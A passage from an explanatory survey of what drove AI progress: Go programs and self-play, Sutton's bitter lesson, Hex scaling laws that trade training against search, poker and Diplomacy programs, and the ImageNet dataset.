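| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Between March 2016 and October 2017, AlphaGo's rating rose by 1,446 points while the number of TPUs used in play fell by a factor of twelve, so more test-time compute cannot explain the rise. Search still mattered a great deal. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, 2,130 points below the full program. That gap understates search's contribution, because the network had learned its moves from search results.

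The case for self-play as the decisive cause is weaker than the name AlphaGo Zero suggests. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and kept some hand-written features. It won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals and was 1,119 Elo points stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. More than three-quarters of the gain from that version to AlphaGo Zero therefore came before DeepMind gave up human games.

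Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had already learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. They lacked deep networks and did not use search in the training loop. DeepMind trained four networks on one fixed set of self-play games to isolate the effect of network design. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual network, a type developed for image recognition, added more than 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

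The role of training compute is harder to assess, because DeepMind didn't run the new algorithm with the resources of an earlier decade. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. A run of AlphaGo Zero's size would hardly have been practical five years earlier, though later work showed that much of the computation was avoidable.

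*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which also started from random play. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 or so that ELF had used. Wu removed groups of improvements one at a time in two-day training runs and estimated how much longer training would take without each.

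| Improvement | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Deep search on only some moves, so that the program finishes more games | 1.37 times |
| Forced trials of unusual moves, with wasted trials left out of the training target | 1.25 times |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
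| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

The first four could apply to many other problems and together give a factor of about 3.6. The last two depend on Go and give about 2.6. Predicting ownership helps because a wrong prediction points to the area of the board the network misjudged, which a lost game by itself doesn't do. Multiplied together, all six give about nine, well short of fifty. Wu suspects that several of them help more in longer runs, and attributes some of the remainder to differences in implementation.

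These savings may not carry over unchanged to chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that Go training may benefit most from finishing more long games, and chess training from searching more positions. Large training runs also continued after training became more efficient. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the 513 GPU-days that had been enough to beat ELF.

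Together, the experiments indicate that the final rise in playing strength came mostly from better algorithms, if those include network design as well as search. Growing compute made those algorithms practical. Self-play supplied data that human games could not and removed the need for an expert to learn from, but a program did not have to start from scratch to become superhuman.

### The bitter lesson

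*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) treats Go as one instance of a general pattern. Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argues that researchers usually plan as if computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. This works for a while, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton says two kinds of method, search and learning, keep benefiting from extra compute. In both chess and Go, researchers first tried to avoid search by using human understanding of the game, and they succeeded only after embracing search, about twenty years later in Go than in chess.

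KataGo gives a rough idea of how much human knowledge of Go helps. Its Go-specific improvements cut training time by a factor of about 2.6. Compute in Go programs had doubled every year since 1990, and at that pace a general method would make up the difference in about 16 months. Researchers keep adding such knowledge because it is useful in the meantime.

Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, objects that the winning systems also depend on human ingenuity, now applied elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, and a network would take far more computation to learn that from scratch. Brooks adds that most problems still need someone to design a suitable network and training procedure. AlphaGo Zero supports the point. It received the board as a 19 × 19 grid, and its training used the fact that the rules of Go stay the same under rotation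 and reflection. DeepMind's two changes to the network design raised its Elo rating by about 1,200 points.

A reader commenting on Brooks's essay suggested reconciling the two views by building in constraints that rule out wrong solutions but not right ones. Sutton, too, accepts convolution and certain invariances as part of modern vision systems. AlphaZero is a partial test of this idea, because DeepMind stopped using Go's symmetries and removed most game-specific tuning. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, and the same design learned chess and shogi. Much of what people built into the system had therefore become general, although the design still required two players, known rules and a visible board.

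Some evidence also comes from outside games. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a review of twenty years of papers from a computer-vision conference, which found that the field had largely followed Sutton's principles. That mainly shows what researchers chose to do. The same article describes a reinforcement-learning study that provides more direct evidence, in which general ways of stabilising a network's training outperformed techniques designed specially for reinforcement learning.

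Sutton's account is better at explaining which methods win than when. The compute available to Go programs grew for decades, but people still had to invent Monte Carlo tree search and develop deep networks for images. A forecaster in 2005 who fully accepted Sutton's account could not have used it to predict when either would arrive.

### Whether Go was ahead of its trend

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had expected a win over a professional to be at least a decade away. Grace had found in 2013 that progress in Go and five other areas was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. AlphaGo broke that pattern. On a single machine, it was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone, a gap that growth in compute alone, at about 74 points a year, would have taken 13 years to close. Progress after 2006 was faster, with the best programs gaining roughly 1,500 points in nine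 years, and at that rate closing the gap would have taken about six years.

Extra hardware during play explains little of AlphaGo's 961-point lead over Crazy Stone. At 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, Crazy Stone would have needed about 8,000 times the compute to close the gap. The single-machine AlphaGo had one and a half times as many CPUs, plus eight GPUs. The resources used to develop AlphaGo may explain more. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about a month, not counting the self-play games, and the 2016 paper has 20 authors. Earlier Go programs typically came from one person or a small group. Nobody has measured how much Crazy Stone would have improved with a comparable team and budget.

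Other programs were also improving quickly. Facebook's Darkforest, built by one or two researchers, combined a neural network with tree search and had reached a solid 5-dan amateur rank. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly ranked at about 7 dan, reportedly with the help of neural networks. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from the trend and predicted superhuman Go within four years. Progress then slowed, so AlphaGo arrived earlier than the 2014 trend suggested, though slightly later than Yamashita had predicted.

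DeepMind probably brought the crossing forward by a few years, as IBM had done in chess, rather than by a decade. The jump was so large partly because GPUs and image networks had been improving for years before anyone applied them seriously to Go, and Go programs then gained from much of that progress at once.

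## Hex: strength bought by training or by search

DeepMind reported only a few very large training runs for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so it is hard to tell how well the same method would have done with less compute. Researchers can test this with modest compute in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The board can be any size, so researchers can make the game harder without changing the rules. On small boards a program can also learn to play perfectly, so researchers can measure strength against a fixed maximum.

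For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. The agents learned through self-play, as AlphaZero does, with a search of 64 simulations per move. Their networks were tiny, some with only one layer of a single neuron, and two layers of 512 neurons were enough for perfect play on the largest board. Evaluating a position with that two-layer network took about 1/4,000 as much computation as with ELF OpenGo's. Jones rated the snapshots by playing them against one another, set perfect play at zero, and recorded the best rating reached with each amount of training compute.

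### How strength grows with training

On every board, the best agents played no better than random with very little compute. Above some minimum, their rating rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it levelled off at perfect play. Before the experiment, Jones did not know whether ratings would jump at some point, perhaps because an agent had hit on a key insight, but no jumps appeared.

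The fitted line for the rising part is

R = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · n − 4,400

Here R is the rating (negative for anything short of perfect play), C the training compute in operations and n the number of cells along one side of the board. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points on any board. Each increase of one in n lowers the rating by 430 points, and an agent needs about seven times the compute to make up the loss. Perfect play takes roughly 10¹¹ operations of training on the 3 × 3 board and 10¹⁶ on the 9 × 9 board. Jones could predict results on larger boards from those on smaller ones, and the predictions improved with each board added to the fit.

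The exact slope depends on how the ratings are calculated. When Jones rated every agent by its games against a single top player, the slope was 600 points, though the shape stayed the same.

Jones takes the slope to mean that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, and compares this to a lottery. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins with probability 2/3. Training might work similarly, with each agent picking the best from a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence. The match is also only approximate, since a slope of 510 points means the agent with twice the compute wins 71% of games.

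### Trading training for search

An agent can also play better by searching more on each move. Jones varied the search from one simulation to 512 and found the combinations of training and search that give equal strength on the 9 × 9 board:

log₁₀ T = −1.2 · log₁₀ C + 0.004 · R + 29

T is the test-time compute, in operations per move. Suppose the goal is a rating of −500, 500 points below perfect play.

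1. With 10¹⁵ operations of training, log₁₀ T = −18 − 2 + 29 = 9, so the agent needs about a billion operations per move.
2. With 10¹⁶ operations of training, log₁₀ T = −19.2 − 2 + 29 = 7.8, so it needs about 63 million.

Ten times the training therefore replaces about 16 times the search, or 15 times in Jones's rounding. The amounts are rough because the published coefficients are rounded, but the ratio is the same whatever strength is chosen. The second agent takes 9 × 10¹⁵ more operations to train and saves about 940 million on each move, so the extra training reduces total computation only after roughly ten million moves. For a single match, more search would take far less computation than more training.

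Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that the two substitute for each other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The substitution has limits in both directions, because an agent cannot use less than one simulation and, beyond a certain point, more search adds little.

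With training held fixed, the formula gives about 250 points for ten times the search. That is close to the 242 points for chess and 246 for Go that Thompson and colleagues found, although their figures also include improvements in the programs. The 500 points for training include some extra test-time compute, because Jones kept the number of simulations at 64 but larger networks need more operations for each one.

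### Other games, and where the line breaks

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same kind of line in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid to line up four, and in Pentago they line up five on a board whose quarters rotate. The study rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, and repeated each training run six times. Averaging the repeats gave nearly the same slope as picking the best agents, so the line does not come from a few lucky runs.

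Neumann and Gros express the slope as an exponent. If an agent's strength grows as its compute raised to the power α, its expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

where C₁ is its own training compute and C₂ its opponent's. A straight line in Elo points is the same relation on another scale, with α equal to the slope divided by 400. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 points for ten times the compute, even though a Pentago player can have up to 288 moves to choose from and a Connect Four player at most seven. In Hex it is about 1.3. An agent with twice the compute of its opponent can therefore expect a score of 59% in Connect Four and 71% in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why the games differ so much. One possible reason is that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while they changed only the width.

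They also worked out how large a network should be for a given compute budget. When compute was plentiful, a network ten times larger gained about 350 points. Together, the two relations imply that ten times the compute should go to a network about four times larger, with the rest spent on longer training. By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small. The training curves offer some support for this. Both programs improved very little late in training, whereas the best use of a fixed budget is to train a larger network and stop while it is still improving.

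If the rule holds for Go, DeepMind could have reached a higher rating with the same training compute. But Go and chess are much larger games, and DeepMind used a different type of network. A smaller network also evaluates more positions within a time limit, which can make it the better choice for a match.

More compute does not always help, however. In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from a row of pits. Ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

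The proposed cause is how often different positions come up, since networks tend to learn common positions first. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and games diverge, so the most common positions are openings. In Oware and checkers, the board empties and many games reach the same few endings. The largest Oware network kept getting better at judging endings throughout training, but its judgement of openings improved at first and then got worse. The gain is worth less than the loss, because even a simple search can handle most endings. Neumann and Gros suggest that openings are easier to forget because their value changes as the players improve, while the result of an ending is nearly settled.

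The evidence for this explanation is mostly a correlation, and the pattern is less clear in checkers. Leaving the late positions out of training would not solve the problem on its own. In 2022 the two researchers suspected a different cause, how the program encoded the Oware board. When training failed in a similar way on a toy problem, they fixed it with a safeguard from AlphaGo Zero that lets a new network generate training games only after it has beaten the old one. Go and chess may avoid the difficulty because their games usually end with many pieces still on the board.

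### The same trade in other AI systems

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked for tradeoffs between training and test-time compute in several kinds of AI system. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how much of one can be traded for the other in each case, converted here into multiples.

| Technique | Largest range in training compute | Largest range in test-time compute |
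|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Removing unneeded parts of a network | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Many attempts, with a cheap check for the right one | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Many attempts, with a costly check | 10 times | 28 times |

As a rule of thumb, each technique cuts one kind of compute, training or inference, about tenfold and raises the other somewhat more than tenfold. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because many of the techniques work in overlapping ways. Tasks whose answers take little compute to check are the exception. For tree search, the range over which the two kinds of compute can be traded shrinks suddenly to nothing as a program approaches perfect play.

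Where training and search can substitute for each other, a developer who wants to minimize total compute should use similar amounts for each. Epoch AI shows that if ten times the training compute cuts test-time compute by a factor of 10^α, total compute is lowest when training makes up α/(α + 1) of it. At the Hex rate of α = 1.2, training gets 55% and the rest goes to search, added up over every move the program will ever make.

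The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How well does RL scale* (2025), takes Jones's result to mean that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about a thousandfold increase in test-time compute, but Jones's own slope gives about 250-fold.

More recent data on language models point to a similar exchange. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared how much text models had to generate to score 70% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens (word fragments), and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. The ratio of about 14 is close to the 15 in Hex, but this is partly accidental, because larger models use more operations per token and the ratio in compute is therefore probably lower. The models also came from different developers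 and may have differed in more than training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla also found that gains level off as a model generates more text. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that for some tasks, no amount of test-time compute is enough until the model has had more training.

### What smooth returns mean for the speed of a crossing

On the 9 × 9 Hex board, random and perfect play are about 1,860 rating points apart by Jones's fitted values, and closing that gap takes about 4,400 times the compute. A small field that doubled its training compute every year would need about twelve years, while a company that arrived with that much compute could do it in one project. The relationship between compute and rating would be the same in both cases, but a chart of ratings by year would show a sudden leap only in the second.

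A chart of ratings against compute would better show whether a new program's strength comes from more compute or a new method. The chart has to include training compute as well as compute used during play, because heavy training lets a program play well on little hardware, which can otherwise look like the result of better software.

AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played far better than the version that beat Lee Sedol while using a twelfth as many TPUs. At the Hex exchange rate between training and search, about eight times as much training would have made up for the smaller machine without any new algorithm. That much training would only have matched the earlier version's strength, and the Hex rate may not apply to Go. Still, part of the reduction in hardware that seems to come from better algorithms could have come from more training.

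The Hex results come from boards with at most 81 cells, against 361 points in Go. Hex also has the exact rules and fast simulation that self-play needs, and Jones could run about 32,000 games at once on a graphics processor. In a domain without such a simulator, a system might run out of useful practice long before extra compute took it to the top of the performance curve.

None of these experiments rated human players. Jones measured strength relative to perfect play, and Neumann and Gros checked their agents against a perfect program for Connect Four and a nearly perfect one for Pentago. The results therefore show how much compute it takes to go from random to perfect play, but not how much of that is needed to cross the human range. In Hex, crossing it would take ten times the compute if a beginner and the best human were 500 points apart, and about a thousand times if they were 1,500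 points apart.

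## Poker and Diplomacy: where self-play is enough and where it is not

Self-play works so well in Go, chess and Hex partly because these games have two players with opposed interests who both see the whole board. Poker players hold hidden cards, yet programs that learned from self-play without human games beat professionals. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, the same approach beat top players in a two-player version but did poorly in the usual seven-player game. Game theory explains much of the difference.

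### When an equilibrium strategy cannot lose

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, with each move equally likely. A player who does this wins, draws and loses equally often whatever the opponent does, so the average result is zero.

The same protection exists in every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When a player uses an equilibrium strategy, the opponent cannot gain more by changing strategy, so the player cannot lose more. If the game gives both sides equal chances, an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average against anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that suitable self-play algorithms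 converge to such a strategy. With enough computing power and memory, these algorithms could solve any finite game of this kind without data from human games.

The guarantee does not extend to large wins. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who almost always plays rock. An equilibrium player can win more in poker, because many mistakes lose money even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them.

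Now suppose that both players score a point whenever they choose the same move. It is an equilibrium for both to always play rock, and another for both to always play paper. Self-play may settle on rock, and two copies of the program will then score every round. But the program will score nothing with people who are used to playing paper, while random moves would earn a third of a point per round on average. More self-play would not help, because the program already plays perfectly with its own copies.

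With a third player, the guarantee can fail even if gains and losses add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three choose at random, they are at equilibrium and break even on average. But if two of them always show heads while the third still chooses at random, the third pays two points in half the rounds and loses an average of one point per round. To avoid this, the third player has to know the others' habit.

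### Poker: learning from regret

The main test for poker programs was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two hidden cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ in Go. AlphaZero's kind of search does not carry over directly, because a position in poker has no fixed value. A large bet with weak cards may succeed if the player usually makes large bets with strong cards, but not if the player bluffs all the time.

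Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a way to learn such a balance, called counterfactual regret minimisation. In its basic form, it has five steps:

1. Two copies of a program play a hand, choosing at random at first. Each decision depends only on what that player can see: its own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far.
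2. At each decision point, the program calculates what every possible action would have earned against the other copy's current strategy. It subtracts what its own current mix of actions earned. The difference is its regret for not having chosen that action.
3. It adds this regret to a running total for the action.
4. In the next hand, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or at random if no total is positive.
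5. After many hands, it takes the average of all the strategies it has used.

If the totals are −10 for folding, 20 for calling and 60 for raising, the program next calls a quarter of the time and raises three-quarters of the time. The averaging matters because the current strategy can keep changing. In rock-paper-scissors, a copy that favours rock leads the other to favour paper, which then leads the first to favour scissors, but each move's average frequency approaches one-third.

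Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if both copies' average regret is below ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of equilibrium. The upper limit they proved on this regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of repetitions, so four times as many repetitions halve the limit. The link between regret and equilibrium depends on the two players having opposed interests.

No-limit poker was too large to solve this way directly, so programs grouped similar hands and bets together and solved the smaller game, which lost important detail. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to professionals by 91 milli-big-blinds (thousandths of the larger forced bet that starts each hand) per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

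Two programs beat professionals within about two years of Claudico's defeat. Both recalculated their strategy during play to fit the current situation, so they relied less on a stored solution to a simplified game. The first, DeepStack, played 33 professionals in November and December 2016 and won by 492 milli-big-blinds per hand over 44,852 hands (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*). Eleven players completed the planned 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. It looked a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth after that. The researchers had trained the network on millions of random poker situations that they had solved by regret minimisation.

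Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, a program that played four specialists in the two-player game in January 2017. It won by 147 milli-big-blinds per hand over 120,000 hands and beat each of the four individually. Libratus first computed an overall strategy through self-play, then worked out later betting rounds in more detail as they arose. Overnight, it calculated responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and its stored strategy did not cover. The professionals' bets therefore influenced what it calculated, though it did not learn to play by imitating the professionals.

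DeepStack's larger margin does not show that it was the better program. Brown and Sandholm object that its opponents did not specialise in two-player poker and that DeepStack had never shown it could beat the leading earlier programs. Libratus beat the previous best program, Baby Tartanian8, by 63 milli-big-blinds per hand. When Libratus used only its stored strategy, it lost to the same program by 8, a statistical tie. Most of its advantage over earlier software therefore came from using computation better during play.

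DeepStack came from universities in Alberta and Prague, and Libratus came from Carnegie Mellon. This counts against the idea that only industrial money can produce a rapid advance past professionals. Both teams still needed substantial hardware. Generating the training examples for one of DeepStack's networks took more than 175 processor-core years on a research cluster, and Libratus used a supercomputing centre in Pittsburgh. Both projects built on nearly twenty years of work on computer poker.

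Adding more players removed the guarantee, but Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, still won at six-player poker. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, and two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. Self-play probably still worked because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

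### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy gives players many such opportunities. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. They choose their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but the support order has to match the attack exactly. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but in the "no-press" version they cannot exchange messages and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

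In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, but DORA calculated an approximate equilibrium for each turn instead of searching a tree of moves. A player can often choose among more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders, so a neural network proposed a small number to consider, and the program tried variations on those.

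In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. So the huge number of possible moves was not what limited self-play. DORA also surpassed people without reaching an exact equilibrium, since a program the team trained to exploit its weaknesses won about 86% of games even against DORA's stronger setting.

The result was very different with seven players. Scores in a game add up to 100%, so equally strong players would average 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program trained on human games, scored 11%. In the reverse arrangement, one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, so each program did badly among players with different habits.

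The most telling test used two versions of DORA trained separately, with the same rules and method but different random starting points. One copy of either version scored only 3 to 8% against six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each version had settled on its own equilibrium. Two allies might agree, for example, that one attacks while the other supports, but the plan fails if each expects the other to attack.

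### Keeping self-play close to human play

The next program, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a model that imitated human players. The 2022 team gave it the objective

U = u − λ · D

Here u is the expected game score, D measures how far the program's choices depart from the imitation model's, and λ sets the penalty for departing from them. In its simplest form, the method gives each action a probability proportional to

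τ · exp(Q/λ)

where τ is the probability that the imitation model assigns to the action and Q is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but B is worth two percentage points more. With λ = 0.1, the method chooses B 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it chooses B 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 almost always. Diplodocus used a range of values to predict the other players, some of them imitating people closely and others playing more for score. It used a low value for most of its own moves, so it could take advantage of those predictions without copying human mistakes.

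The team tested several kinds of training in games against a mixed pool of programs, then entered four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, and each program played 50 games.

| Training | Average score against programs | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone (DORA) | 13% | 13% |
| Human games first, then ordinary self-play | 15% | not entered |
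| The same, but with human-trained order suggestions kept fixed during self-play | 20% | not entered |
| Best response to a model of human players | 18% | 23% |
| Self-play kept close to human play (two versions of Diplodocus) | 28% and 29% | 27% and 26% |

In Diplomacy, starting from human games helped little if self-play was then free to drift away from human habits. The largest gains came from keeping the model of human play in use throughout training. In Go, by contrast, a program could abandon human games and become stronger.

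The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games, while DORA ranked 32nd. The Diplodocus scores had standard errors of four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. Its lead over DORA is much clearer.

Cicero appeared in the same year and played the full game, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how they built it from a language model and a planning program. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, then chose Cicero's moves. The language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed many that were nonsensical, inconsistent or harmful to Cicero's position.

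The team had records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included dialogue, for a total of 12.9 million messages. The language model had also learned from internet text. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so the training games had no dialogue. Instead, the program used a model of human moves that already reflected how people coordinated after talking.

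Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league and had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This is strong by human standards, but it does not show that Cicero had passed the best players. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, and Cicero did not plan how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of a game.

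### A simulator of rules and a simulator of people

A simulator of the rules can calculate what happens once every player has chosen a move, but it cannot predict which moves people will choose. In a two-player game with opposed interests, a program does not need that prediction, because no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. When success depends on matching other people's expectations, the program also needs information about those people, which it can get from records of their behaviour or from practice with them, but not from faster hardware alone.

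Later work with language models has made this limit less severe in practice. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained models on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game whose scoring can be changed to make the players partners, opponents or something in between. After several rounds of self-play, the models scored 14 to 17 times as much with one another as before. With people, they scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the original models, in both cooperative and competitive versions.

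This is evidence that self-play can improve cooperation with people even when nothing guarantees that it will. But unlike DORA, which started from the rules alone, these models had already learned a shared language and seen many examples of how people bargain through pretraining on human text. The smaller gain with people also suggests that part of what the models learned worked mainly with copies of themselves.

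Researchers have since tested general language models in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compared 16 models in the full game, with selected models playing France in 20 games against the same opponents. This helps rank the models against one another but does not show how they would do against strong human players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared how models and people negotiate and found that fine-tuning, or further training for the task, made the models' tactics more human-like, though similar tactics do not necessarily mean equal skill. Language models have improved greatly since Cicero, but these studies do not show whether the models have passed the best human Diplomacy players.

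## ImageNet: what a large labelled dataset made possible

Classifying photographs, like cooperating with people in Diplomacy, requires information that simulating rules cannot provide. A program can determine who won a game of Go from the rules, but people have to label a great many photographs before it can learn to tell a Siamese cat from a Burmese. In 2010, PASCAL VOC, then the main object recognition contest, provided 19,737 photographs in 20 categories. ImageNet eventually provided more than 14 million in nearly 22,000 categories.

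### How the photographs got their labels

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, began with WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning and contains about 80,000 noun concepts. They wanted 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of these concepts and collected them in four steps:

1. They entered each concept's names into several image search engines, in English and four other languages, and gathered over 10,000 candidates per concept on average.
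2. Only about a tenth of search results showed the right thing. The team therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the candidates against a definition.
3. For each concept, at least ten workers voted on every photograph in a small sample. The team used these votes to work out how much agreement it needed. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a photograph showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat.
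4. Workers voted on the remaining photographs until the confidence in each was high enough.

An independent check found 99.7% of the labels correct.

The project could hardly have started much earlier. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) recount that they first planned to employ undergraduates. One person would have needed 19 years without a break to check 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 concepts three times, at two images a second. They also considered having software do part of the labelling, but a dataset made that way could be no better than the best algorithms of its time. Instead, they used Mechanical Turk to recruit 49,000 workers in 167 countries between 2007 and 2010.

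From 2010 to 2017, a yearly contest used part of the collection. Programs were trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and tested on others whose labels the organisers withheld. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The results up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

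| Year | Winning method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Several convolutional networks combined | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

### What AlexNet combined

Convolutional networks dated from 1989. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), at the University of Toronto, used graphics processors (GPUs) to train one on the new dataset. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable parameters. They also used dropout, a new technique that switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less.

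None of these ingredients was enough by itself. The contest photographs had been available for two years, but teams without neural networks had made little progress on them. Their best entry in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2012 teams, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. When Krizhevsky and colleagues tested their network on the 2010 photographs, its error was below 19%, against 28.2% for that year's winner, so the data for a large improvement had been there from the start of the contest.

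GPUs alone had not been enough either. A team from the University of Amsterdam used one in 2011 to train an older kind of classifier, with no comparable jump. A yearly contest had also not been enough, as PASCAL VOC had run one since 2005. *Introduction to Computer Vision* argues that a shared competition drives progress and a large dataset alone does not. The ImageNet contest did help AlexNet's approach spread. Most entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and the number of entries rose from 35 in 2010 to 172 in 2016.

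It is harder to tell how AlexNet would have done with fewer photographs. When the Toronto team added more ImageNet photographs to the contest set, the error fell from 16.4% to 15.3%. That gain is small next to AlexNet's ten-point lead over the runner-up, who had the same contest data. Methods had also improved since 1989. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy more than halved a 1989 network's error by updating it with modern techniques, without additional data or compute.

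The dataset was probably necessary for the breakthrough of 2012, but it was already available by then. The breakthrough still required a team that would train a large convolutional network on all those photographs, with hardware fast enough to finish.

### The case for data first

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that a lack of datasets may have held back AI more than a lack of algorithms did. For each of six well-known advances, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset released.

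| Advance | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
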